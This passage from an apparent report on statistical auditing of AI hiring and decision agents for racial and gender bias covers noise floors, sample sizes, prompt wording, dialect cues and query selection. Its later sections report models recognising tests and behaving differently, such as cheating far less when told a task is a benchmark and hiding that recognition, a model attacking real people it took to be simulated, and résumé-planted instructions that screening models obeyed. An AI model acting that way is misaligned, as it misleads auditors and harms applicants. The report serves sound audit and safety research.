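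This doesn't depend on the normal curve. Take any value *x* on the scale, and let F(x) be the chance that a single score is no higher than *x*. Then *x* lies within the range of *k* scores unless all of them fall on the same side of it, so the chance that it lies within the range is 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k. Adding this up over the whole scale gives the average length of the range:

Expected range of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

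For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent of the range is whether all the groups receive the same answer. If a model approves 10% of the time regardless of the name, two runs disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Six runs include at least one disagreement 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ = 46.9% of the time, which is 2.60 times as often. The table shows how the exaggeration grows with the number of groups when there is no bias.

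| Groups compared | Scores (normal curve) | Decisions, 50% approved | Decisions, 10% approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.00 | 3.62 |

### A matched floor and a shuffling test

The fix is to calculate a noise floor for the same number of groups. Morla and colleagues measured how much the scores for each profile varied between identical calls. They then simulated sets of six scores with that much noise and no name effect, and calculated the average range. In the example above, they would compare the observed range with 12.7 points instead of 5.6. A ratio of observed range to noise floor of about 1 means the six names produced no more spread than six identical calls would.

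The matched floor can still miss a small bias that always favours the same group, so the team also used a randomisation test. If names have no effect, the six scores for a profile could just as easily have gone to the six names in any other order. The test therefore shuffles the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data have a gap at least as large as the real one. Moving labels between profiles would mix strong applicants with weak ones. The test makes no assumption about the distribution of the noise.

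The range cannot be the test statistic here. Suppose an applicant receives scores of 68, 70, 71, 73, 74 and 77. The range is 9 points no matter which name received which score, so every shuffle gives the same result as the real data. The test would never detect bias, even if white men received the lowest score on every profile.

Morla and colleagues instead averaged each group's scores over all the profiles and took the gap between the highest and lowest averages. If one group consistently scores slightly lower, its average falls, and shuffling the labels disrupts the pattern. With enough profiles, this test can detect a two-point penalty that would be hard to see in a range of 12.7 points.

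### What AgentFairBench found

The study covers 7,909 decisions that four models made in June and August 2026. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers ran themselves at temperature zero. The profiles described 24 job applicants, 12 borrowers and 12 patients, and the researchers made sure that only the name hinted at race or gender.

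They also varied the instructions to make them more like an agent's. Some versions told the model to decide directly, while others told it to reason step by step, simulate a panel with an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether it wanted one more piece of information. Another version added neutral text to the direct instruction to check whether a longer prompt alone made a difference.

Despite the benchmark's name, no model used a tool. Each decision came from a single call, the panel was simulated within one response, and requests for information went unanswered. The study therefore tests single decisions under agent-style instructions and can't replace audits of agents that take actions.

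The original mistake, a mismatched comparison, put 32 of 40 combinations of model, domain and instructions above the noise floor. With the matched floor, only ten remained above it. The researchers attribute these ten to models that hardly varied between identical calls, which makes the floor almost zero and the ratio meaningless. In one hiring test, Llama's scores had an average range of only 1.23 points, but this was 17 times its noise floor.

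Some of those 40 combinations used overlapping data, so the main analysis covers 34. In two of these, both with Llama, the range was clearly wider than the noise, but the randomisation test found no consistent order among the groups. It did find one in four other combinations, all in hiring:

| Model and instructions | Range ÷ matched floor | p-value, corrected for 34 tests | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
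| Sonnet, direct decision | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Sonnet, simulated panel | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.88 |
| Fable, simulated panel | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| Llama, direct decision | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.97 |

In all four, white male names had the lowest average score, and the gap between the highest and lowest group averages was 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. None of these gaps exceeded the corresponding noise floor, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have missed all four.

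The direction agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that most newer models favour Black names, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values suggest. The randomisation test shows that the groups differ, but not which group is responsible. Each group had only five names, and ten volunteers rated the white male names harder to pronounce than those of all but one of the other groups. Of two Haiku results that narrowly missed significance, one put white men lowest and the other put Black men lowest, with a gap of 4.5 points, the largest in the study. The researchers also changed which results counted towards the correction after seeing the data. They disclose that six results would have been significant under their original rule and three under a stricter correction. However, white men also came last in the 12 hiring profiles that the team added after the first round, which supports the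 finding.

Sonnet's impact ratio of 0.77 was the only one of the 34 below the usual warning level of 0.8. It advanced 50.0% of applications with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. With 24 profiles run twice each, that is 24 and 31 applications out of 48, a difference of seven. The 0.8 rule doesn't account for chance. It also compares the lowest of several rates with the highest, so, like any other range, it tends to exaggerate differences between groups. New York's required audits have this problem whenever some of the groups are small.

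Morla and colleagues predicted that any bias would grow as the instructions became more agent-like. It did not grow steadily in any of the three domains, though Llama's ratio in lending jumped at the last step, when the model could ask for more information. The study is too small to rule out the prediction.

### What sample size buys

Whether an audit finds a small bias can depend on how many profiles it uses. The June 2026 version of *AgentFairBench* covered only 864 decisions by Haiku, plus a repeat run, and found no effect of race or gender. The larger study found four significant hiring results, but none of them was significant on the original 12 profiles.

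Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Morla and colleagues estimated it by simulating their own test with a penalty for one group. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, a test with 12 profiles and two runs per name would detect a 4-point penalty 77% of the time and a 2.5-point penalty 33% of the time. With 24 profiles, the figures rise to 98% and 66%. Detecting the smaller penalty 97% of the time takes about 50 profiles with two runs or 36 with three. The team recommends 36 profiles with three runs, because this needs almost the same number of calls and the extra run gives a better estimate of the noise.

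Like Vohra and Ravikiran, they also checked that their software could recover a bias they had planted. But the planted penalty was 25 points, so recovering it is little evidence that the software could detect a penalty of two or three points.

Running the same profiles more times does not make up for having too few of them. Young and Matthews asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, to assess patients' pain and decide on opioids, using six cases of their own and 50 from an earlier study. With six cases, the strongest possible evidence of bias is a difference in the same direction in all six, which happens by chance 2 times in 64, or 3.1%. They compared seven groups with white men, and 3.1% is not significant after correction for seven tests. Running each of the six cases a thousand times would not change this, so they relied mainly on the other 50.

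None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. Correcting within each configuration separately left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. On the 50 cases, 237 of 238 comparisons could rule out a difference in pain ratings of more than a quarter of a point on a scale of 0 to 10, but only 170 of 238 could rule out a gap of five percentage points in the decision to offer an opioid. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. White men received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

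Young and Matthews give a formula that an auditor can use to plan a test. The smallest average difference that *n* matched pairs will detect 80% of the time is:

Detectable difference = 2.80 × s ÷ √n

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For a yes-or-no decision with little bias, s² is roughly the flip rate, which is close to the noise floor. Suppose an employer claims that changing a candidate's name shifts the chance of being shortlisted by less than two percentage points. If the agent's noise floor is 8.7%, *s* is about 0.295, and the auditor needs about 1,700 pairs to detect a two-point gap. A floor of 2.5% would require about 490 pairs, and a floor of 23.7% about 4,600. Detecting a one-point gap would require four times as many pairs. These figures are for samples in which every pair uses a different profile.

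Bertrand and Mullainathan could not test any single employer on this scale, but an auditor with access to one firm's model could cheaply submit 1,700 pairs in a day. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for 58,080 responses, running some of the models on their own computer. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost them $2.98 for 3,120 responses, so 1,700 pairs would cost a little over $3. Reasoning makes a test more expensive, and turning it on raised the cost of 3,120 responses from GLM-4.6 from $0.50 to $6.81. Morla and colleagues put the cost of a full AgentFairBench run, with 1,080 calls, at about $2.20 on Haiku.

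These prices are for short prompts and single decisions. The median AgentFairBench prompt was about 212 word fragments long. An agent that reads 200 applications of 1,000 fragments each processes nearly a thousand times as much text, even before it searches the web. Each run also gives the auditor only one shortlist.

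## Covering the range of wordings and contexts

Testing an agent's single decisions in one context may cost only about $3, but the agent may go on to work in thousands of other contexts. Suppose a recruitment company runs one agent for all its clients, with 50 job descriptions, 20 texts about employers, 10 versions of the instructions and 6 answer formats:

50 × 20 × 10 × 6 = 60,000 contexts

In the earlier example, detecting a two-point gap took 1,700 pairs of applications. If each context needs that many, a complete test takes 102 million pairs and costs nearly $200,000. One more optional sentence in the instructions would double both figures.

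A fixed scoring model with ten inputs also has a large input space. If each input can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. But only those ten inputs can affect the score, so an auditor can score every applicant in the firm's records from last year and cover the combinations that actually occur.

The agent's auditor can do something similar by drawing a random sample of the contexts in use. As in an opinion poll, the precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Suppose the gap between two groups varies from context to context with a standard deviation of τ, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of *s*. If the auditor tests *k* pairs in each of *m* contexts, then:

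Standard error of the average gap = √(τ² ÷ m + s² ÷ mk)

If *s* = 0.295, as in the earlier example, and τ is three percentage points, putting all 1,700 pairs in a single context gives a standard error of 3.1 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of context. Spreading them over 170 contexts, with ten pairs in each, reduces the standard error to 0.75 points for the same number of requests.

An average can hide a few bad contexts. If 5% of contexts produce a serious bias, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. To detect the bias, the auditor would need to run a full test in each of the 60, which would cost about $200 and is still inexpensive for single decisions. Getting a list of contexts to sample from is harder, because the employer holds it and next year's vacancies may not resemble last year's.

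Applicants also write part of an agent's context. Roy and colleagues put instructions to the screening model inside résumés, and the model followed them about 96% of the time with the least protected prompts. Prompts that clearly separated the résumé from the screening instructions and stated who could change the rules cut the rate to below 6%. Applicants can't instruct a scoring model through a years-of-experience field. An auditor who tests an agent only on résumés without planted instructions would miss the advantage gained by applicants who know to add them.

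### How much the wording matters

The value of sampling many contexts depends on how much a bias varies between them. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that small edits to a prompt produced large changes in the results. They asked which pronoun six open models would use for a person with a given physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. One version began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", and another replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". They repeated this in four kinds of task, including free completion and multiple choice, although some tasks did not work without an instruction.

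For each pair of prompts, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the three pronouns:

Shift = ½ × (|change in *he*| + |change in *she*| + |change in *they*|)

For example, if *he* falls from 60% to 30%, *she* rises from 20% to 25% and *they* rises from 20% to 45%, the shift is 0.30. Zero means nothing changed, and 1 means the two prompts produced no pronouns in common. For most models the average was about 0.5. Mentioning gender had more effect than adding an instruction, with scores of around 0.6, although it barely affected Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias consistently made *they* more likely and *he* less likely.

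Counting the pronouns the models wrote generally gave larger shifts than comparing probabilities, because a small change in probability can flip a choice. Gao and Kreiss then replicated two published benchmarks and edited the prompts to make gender more prominent. The bias scores changed significantly and in some cases reversed.

These results are a good reason to distrust a bias score from a single prompt, but they overstate the effect of rewording alone, because asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" changes the question. The models were also fairly small, and choosing a pronoun for a stranger is very different from deciding whom to hire.

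Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, separated stable preferences from those that depend on one phrasing. They put 4,442 open questions, such as "Choose a random number", to four models 30 times each, then asked the same question in 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket. Their score multiplies two rates:

Bias depth = share of direct answers that give the favourite × share of reframed answers that give it

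One model picked 42 in 73% of direct answers but in only 13% of the scenarios, for a depth of 0.09. When asked for a popular butterfly, it chose the monarch in 100% of direct answers and 93% of the scenarios, for a depth of 0.93. On average, the models had a strong favourite for 53% of the questions, but kept only a quarter of these favourites when the questions were reframed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had strong favourites more often than the two small open models did. A preference for monarchs is harmless, and preferences between demographic groups may behave differently, but an auditor could use the same two-step test to check.

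### Cases where rewording changed little

Measured group preferences have sometimes been much steadier. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to agree or disagree with claims about six workplace topics, including male and female managers and older and younger workers. They tested each claim and its mirror image in 12 languages, with randomly chosen introductions and closing instructions, and collected 43,200 responses. On every topic, all ten models leaned the same way, for example towards female managers and older workers. The models rejected the claims they disfavoured more strongly than they endorsed the opposite ones, so an auditor who tested only one version would have misjudged the strength of the preference. However, these are opinions about groups, and a model might not apply them to a particular applicant.

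In a hiring test, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) replaced a choice between two applicants with a rating of one applicant from 1 to 10. In both formats, post-training moved the models' age bias slightly in the negative direction. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found no effect of rewording on racial gaps in hiring.

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from scoring methods. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six general benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They found that much of the apparent instability arose because rigid scoring rules rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. A yes-or-no hiring decision leaves less room for this error than an open-ended answer.

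Unequal samples can also create a false wording effect. Suppose a model rates a strong application 4 and a weak one 2, regardless of name or wording. In the main test, each group's names appear equally often on both applications, so both groups average 3. To save money, the auditor tries a new wording on a small subset in which white names appear on the strong application twice and the weak one once, while Black names appear on the strong one once and the weak one twice. The averages are now 3.33 and 2.67, and the new wording seems to have produced a large racial gap. The false wording effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiment arose in this way, and it disappeared when they reassigned the names with an equal quota for each application. An auditor who spreads a test over 170 contexts runs this risk in every one, since names are hard to balance across applications with only ten pairs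 per context. Putting both names on the same application in the same context avoids the problem.

Wording can still matter systematically. *DeFrame* (2026) compared positive and negative versions of the same questions, such as whether to approve or to reject someone. On a set of decisions about people, the positive version tended to favour minority groups, and this effect was weaker in the negative version. The difference between versions was generally smaller in larger models. An auditor should therefore test both versions, especially if the firm asks its agent whom to screen out.

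### Dialect and other indirect cues

Most of the audits so far signalled race with a name. Real applicants reveal their background in other ways, and a model that shows no bias across names may still be biased by these other signals.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a sociolinguistic technique in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave 12 models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race in any prompt. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

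The models associated the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". On average, these associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans researchers had recorded in people since 1933. When researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive. The models also matched dialect speakers to less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often. Tests with Appalachian English and with error-filled text showed that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results. An audit that stated each person's race instead of using dialect would have missed this bias.

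Psychologists similarly distinguish what people say about a group from what they associate with it. The Implicit Association Test measures these associations by timing people's reactions to pairs of concepts. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Bai and colleagues, replaced reaction times with prompts that ask a model to associate words with groups or to choose between people. It found stereotypes in models that existing benchmarks had rated as unbiased. This is weaker evidence of discrimination than the dialect results about jobs. As *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, psychologists have long disagreed about what the human test measures, and the associations may simply reflect patterns in ordinary language.

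Newer models still penalise dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone, and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The average gaps were 0.77 for professionalism, 0.69 for education and 0.31 for hireability, and the hireability gap was statistically significant in 14 models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives relevant to housing. The models agree more closely on dialect than on names, where results conflicted.

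The format matters here too, but its effect is the opposite of that in the name tests. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between dialects was larger when the models saw both tweets together. It grew again when the prompt named the dialects, which contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' finding that open mentions of race drew kinder answers. Applications that differed only in the name had usually tied, but tweets in different dialects differ in their wording, which gives the model something to compare.

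That difference also makes dialect results harder to interpret. If a firm's instructions ask for good written English, the firm has told its agent to consider how people write. The auditor then has to decide whether the job justifies that criterion, as the Supreme Court did with Duke Power's diploma rule. People also penalise dialect. Hofmann and colleagues cite experiments in which landlords gave fewer appointments to callers whose voices sounded Black.

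### When different cues disagree

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test whether an auditor would get roughly the same answer from any recognisable cue for a group. The prompts asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models for medical, salary or legal advice that should not depend on race or gender. The researchers signalled the user's identity by name, by dialect, by earlier conversations with real users, or by a plain statement such as "User is a Black male".

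Across three models and three topics, eight of the nine combinations had at least two race cues that clearly showed gaps in opposite directions. The same was true of gender cues. A single cue differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures show how often two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, though they are not quite error rates, since the majority could be wrong. Names usually matched the majority and tended to show almost no gap, while dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations.

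Asking the model to state the person's race, as Gaebler and colleagues did to check their names, does not solve the problem. One of the small models, OLMo 2, never identified a writer as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three, apparently because it was reacting to the language itself. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each one, because a pooled average would hide the differences between them.

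### What remains in an anonymised résumé

Many employers remove names before screening. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, examined the information that remains. They wrote one neutral résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. One version might mention Mandarin and the robotics club, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance. With the neutral originals, this made 4,100 résumés.

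Models could identify ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone. Its accuracy score for gender, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The 32 volunteers who tried the same task did just as well when given all the details, so a human recruiter would also be able to identify ethnicity and gender despite the anonymisation.

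Eighteen models then compared each version with the neutral résumé, or scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers generally came out ahead of those with Malay and Indian markers. Tan and colleagues ran each test with and without a request for a short rationale before the answer, and averaged the results over the models:

| Test and measure (0 is ideal) | No rationale | With rationale |
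|---|---|---|
| Comparison: gap between best and worst group | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Comparison: distance from a 50% win rate | 0.201 | 0.222 |
| Scoring: gap between best and worst group | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| Scoring: distance from always sharing the top score | 0.702 | 0.759 |

All four measures got worse when models were asked for a rationale, but some models improved, and none of the four tests for a consistent direction was significant. This is enough evidence to conclude that asking for a rationale is not a dependable remedy, but too little to conclude that it generally does harm.

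The figure of 0.702 looks alarming because the standard is strict. All 41 résumés for a job would have to receive the same score, and a résumé one point below the best counts as a failure. Some markers may also be relevant to the work, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge this about the robotics club. They reply that the order of the groups was similar across types of occupation. In a smaller test in which only the stated language differed, the Chinese version also won most often in all four models.

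In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept the stated language the same in 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney and changed only a passage about community life and interests. Nine open models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but when the cues were faint, their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models. Yet the background made almost no difference to the scores, and any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

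So a model can recognise a group without treating it differently, at least when language is not among the cues. Chen and Xiao also show that an auditor could easily have concluded otherwise. When they forbade ties in comparisons between résumés, the models mostly picked the résumé listed first, and the selection ratio relative to an Anglo applicant was 0.39, far below the 0.8 warning level. The disparity disappeared when they allowed ties.

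All these tests used cues that someone had thought to try. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automated the search for other cues. Its pipeline found the familiar preference for female candidates in five of seven models. It also found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who knew Spanish, although the job description listed no language requirement. The shifts were about three to five percentage points. An auditor could find such a preference in a scoring model by reading the list of inputs.

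### Choosing the next query

If testing every context would take too many queries, an auditor can try to learn more from each one. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses the answers so far to choose the next questions. It estimates the gap in how well a system ranks people in two groups. For a system that identifies occupations from biographies, the measure for each gender is the chance that a real nurse, for example, gets a higher "nurse" score than someone with another job.

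The algorithm starts with a large pool of texts and works in rounds:

1. It queries the system on a small starting sample, balanced by group and correct answer.
2. It trains two small language models to imitate the system. Both must stay close to every score seen so far, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. It takes the two resulting gaps as upper and lower limits and stops if they are close enough together.
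4. Otherwise, it finds the unused texts on which the two imitators disagree most, queries the system on those, and returns to step 2.

If *h*max and *h*min are the two imitators, the algorithm chooses the texts *x* with the largest values of:

Disagreement = |hmax(x) − hmin(x)|

Only a text on which the imitators differ can help to decide between them, and it will usually rule one of them out.

Hartmann and colleagues first tested this on a hate-speech detector in which they had planted a large bias. To estimate the gap to within 0.02, the algorithm needed an average of 144 queries, while ordinary balanced sampling needed 5,956, or 41 times as many. On biographies scored by GPT-4.1 mini, where the gap was small and unplanted, the algorithm needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. With a looser target of 0.05, the difference on biographies shrank to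 148 queries against 212, and the algorithm did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 or so queries.

The limits were also less reliable on the commercial model. They contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector but only 33% to 37% of the time for the biographies, probably because the small imitators resembled GPT-4.1 mini less closely. The misses were usually small, averaging about 0.01. An auditor could use the limits to decide when to stop, but should not report them as a 95% confidence interval.

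The method requires the auditor to have the pool already. In both tests, the pool held about 50,000 texts, each labelled with the person's group and the correct answer, and the system returned a number for each text. This suits a fixed task with good records, where a scoring model was already easy to audit. The algorithm can choose well among the contexts in the pool, but it cannot reveal a bias that appears only with a prompt outside the pool.

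The money saved is also small. Young and Matthews paid about a tenth of a cent per answer for Claude Haiku 4.5. At that price, the 1,408 queries saved on the biographies are worth about $1.40, and the repeated training needs a graphics processor. Each query saved would be worth far more for an agent that reads 200 applications in each run. But such an agent returns a shortlist instead of a score for each text, and BERT, which Hartmann and colleagues used as an imitator, can process only about 512 word fragments at a time.

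## Whether answers and explanations given under test can be trusted

A matched-application test assumes that the system treats an auditor's application like a real one. This is a safe assumption with a fixed scoring model, though the owner could cheat by showing the auditor a different model from the one in use. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. An auditor can guard against such a swap by rescoring last year's applicants and checking that the results match the firm's records.

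A language model can react to a test without anyone having planned it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It misleads an auditor only if the model also decides differently as a result. Suppose the model treats a share *r* of the auditor's applications as tests, and a share *u* of real ones. Let g(test) be the gap between two groups when the model treats an application as a test, and g(real) the gap when it does not. Then:

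Gap the audit measures = r × g(test) + (1 − r) × g(real)

Gap in real use = u × g(test) + (1 − u) × g(real)

Amount the audit misses = (r − u) × (g(real) − g(test))

Suppose the model recognises 80% of tests (*r*) and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests (*u*). If the gap is half a point when it suspects a test and three points when it doesn't, the audit measures a gap of 1.0 point when the true figure is 2.75. But a high recognition rate alone doesn't discredit an audit, because recognition causes no error if the model suspects a test just as often in real work, or if the suspicion doesn't affect its decisions.

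### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.83 overall, below the 0.92 of a simple human baseline. On transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, the best score was 0.95.

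Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source supplier did better than its predecessors. The choice of questions changed scores by up to 0.08, because questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another. The transcripts' writing style also mattered. On average, the models labelled real conversations as tests 41% of the time when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies and 60% when a Gemini model had. So *u* may be far from zero, at least when a model is asked whether a conversation is a test.

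The main flaw in asking models what a prompt is for is that the question can suggest the answer. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models pick a prompt's purpose from a list, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of disguised prompts, but also for 74% of control prompts that compared no groups. When the models described the purpose in their own words, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. Because the list includes the right answer, a forced choice measures what a model can work out with a hint.

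Researchers can instead read what a model writes while it works and count how often it brings up testing unprompted. This tends to err in the other direction, by undercounting, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran for the system card of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that it had noticed in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%, so the newer model recognised tests more often but disclosed this less.

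More recent models differ in how much they write about being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment test (a test for unwanted conduct). It may have concluded that it was in one less often. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, AISI also found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

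The third source of evidence is the model's internal activity. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more required a link between internal signs of test awareness and a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

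The 96% and the 43% come from different tests with different thresholds, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. All of these figures describe *r*, and an auditor would also need the same measurement on ordinary work to calculate how far an audit is off.

### Whether recognition changes decisions

There is some evidence that recognising a bias test changes a model's decisions, but it is inconclusive. Gao and Kreiss asked whether models that met many fairness tests in training would give more desirable answers to prompts that resemble one. They suggest that instruction training could teach a model to recognise the format, and that training on human ratings could then reward socially acceptable answers. The models they tested shifted towards the pronoun *they*, which fits this account, but the edits to the prompts also changed the question, so the shift may have another cause.

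The larger gaps in Lukk's disguised prompts could also have more than one cause. The prompts hid the test, but they also gave the claimants different stories, and a model with reasons to divide the money unequally may show a bias that equal splits would have hidden. The ties in Vohra and Ravikiran's study could likewise come from recognition of the test or from the identical applications.

An auditor could separate the two by running the same applications with and without a sentence stating that they belong to a fairness audit. The result is the difference between two gaps, each with its own sampling error, so each version needs twice as many pairs as a single gap would. With a noise floor of 8.7%, detecting a two-point change takes about 3,400 pairs with the sentence and 3,400 without it. At the price Young and Matthews paid for Claude Haiku 4.5, the whole test would cost about $13.

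peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did almost exactly this for cheating. The experiment used an artificial task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%, and the difference could easily be chance.

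peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one task, and calls it tentative. An explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than a suspiciously tidy résumé. On the other hand, the model may already have recognised the task as a test in some of the runs without the line, in which case the full effect of recognition is larger than 27 points. The contrast between the two versions is awkward for auditors either way. Someone who had shown that the announcement hardly affected Fable 5.1 could not have assumed the same of the model that replaced it.

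Experiments that directly change a model's processing also suggest that test awareness affects its behaviour. OpenAI's o3 broke rules more often after researchers edited out its speculation about being tested. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. None of these studies measured a gap between demographic groups.

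An auditor also can't assume that an agent always behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's 43% refers to transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, and cheema complains that the company says little about the direction or size of the change. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. A hiring agent that takes applicants to be fictional might likewise treat them with less care than real ones, and the audit would then overstate its bias.

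Auditors can avoid much of this uncertainty by studying decisions that the agent made before anyone planned an audit. Jung and colleagues analysed forms that New York police officers had filled in years earlier, so the officers could not have changed their behaviour for the researchers. Auditors could use an agent's logs in the same way, if the employer has kept them and some record of how the people hired performed. They can also replay real applications through the employer's own software and change only the name. The logs should come from the model being audited, because Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style still affected the verdict after they had regenerated up to nine of the last messages in a conversation.

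Nobody could measure the same effect in a hiring manager, because a manager can't judge 3,400 pairs of applications after being warned of an audit and 3,400 without a warning.

### Stated reasons

An auditor can also read the agent's reasons for rejecting someone. Mullainathan distrusted such explanations when they came from people, describing them as "constructed after the fact". An experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) supports him. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked passers-by which was the best. Of those who chose, 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. People praised the knit or the weave, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

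Language models can also describe a method they did not use. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is not necessarily more reliable than an explanation given afterwards, because a model can settle on an answer early and write a justification on the way to it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that auditors need separate evidence of whether a monitor, usually another model, can use the text to catch problems. A monitor could miss a problem in a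 faithful account that is too long or too technical to follow, or catch one from a remark in an unfaithful account.

Faithfulness is easy to test with matched pairs. The experimenter adds a factor, keeps the cases in which it changes the answer, and checks how many of the written explanations mention it:

Disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the factor ÷ all changed answers

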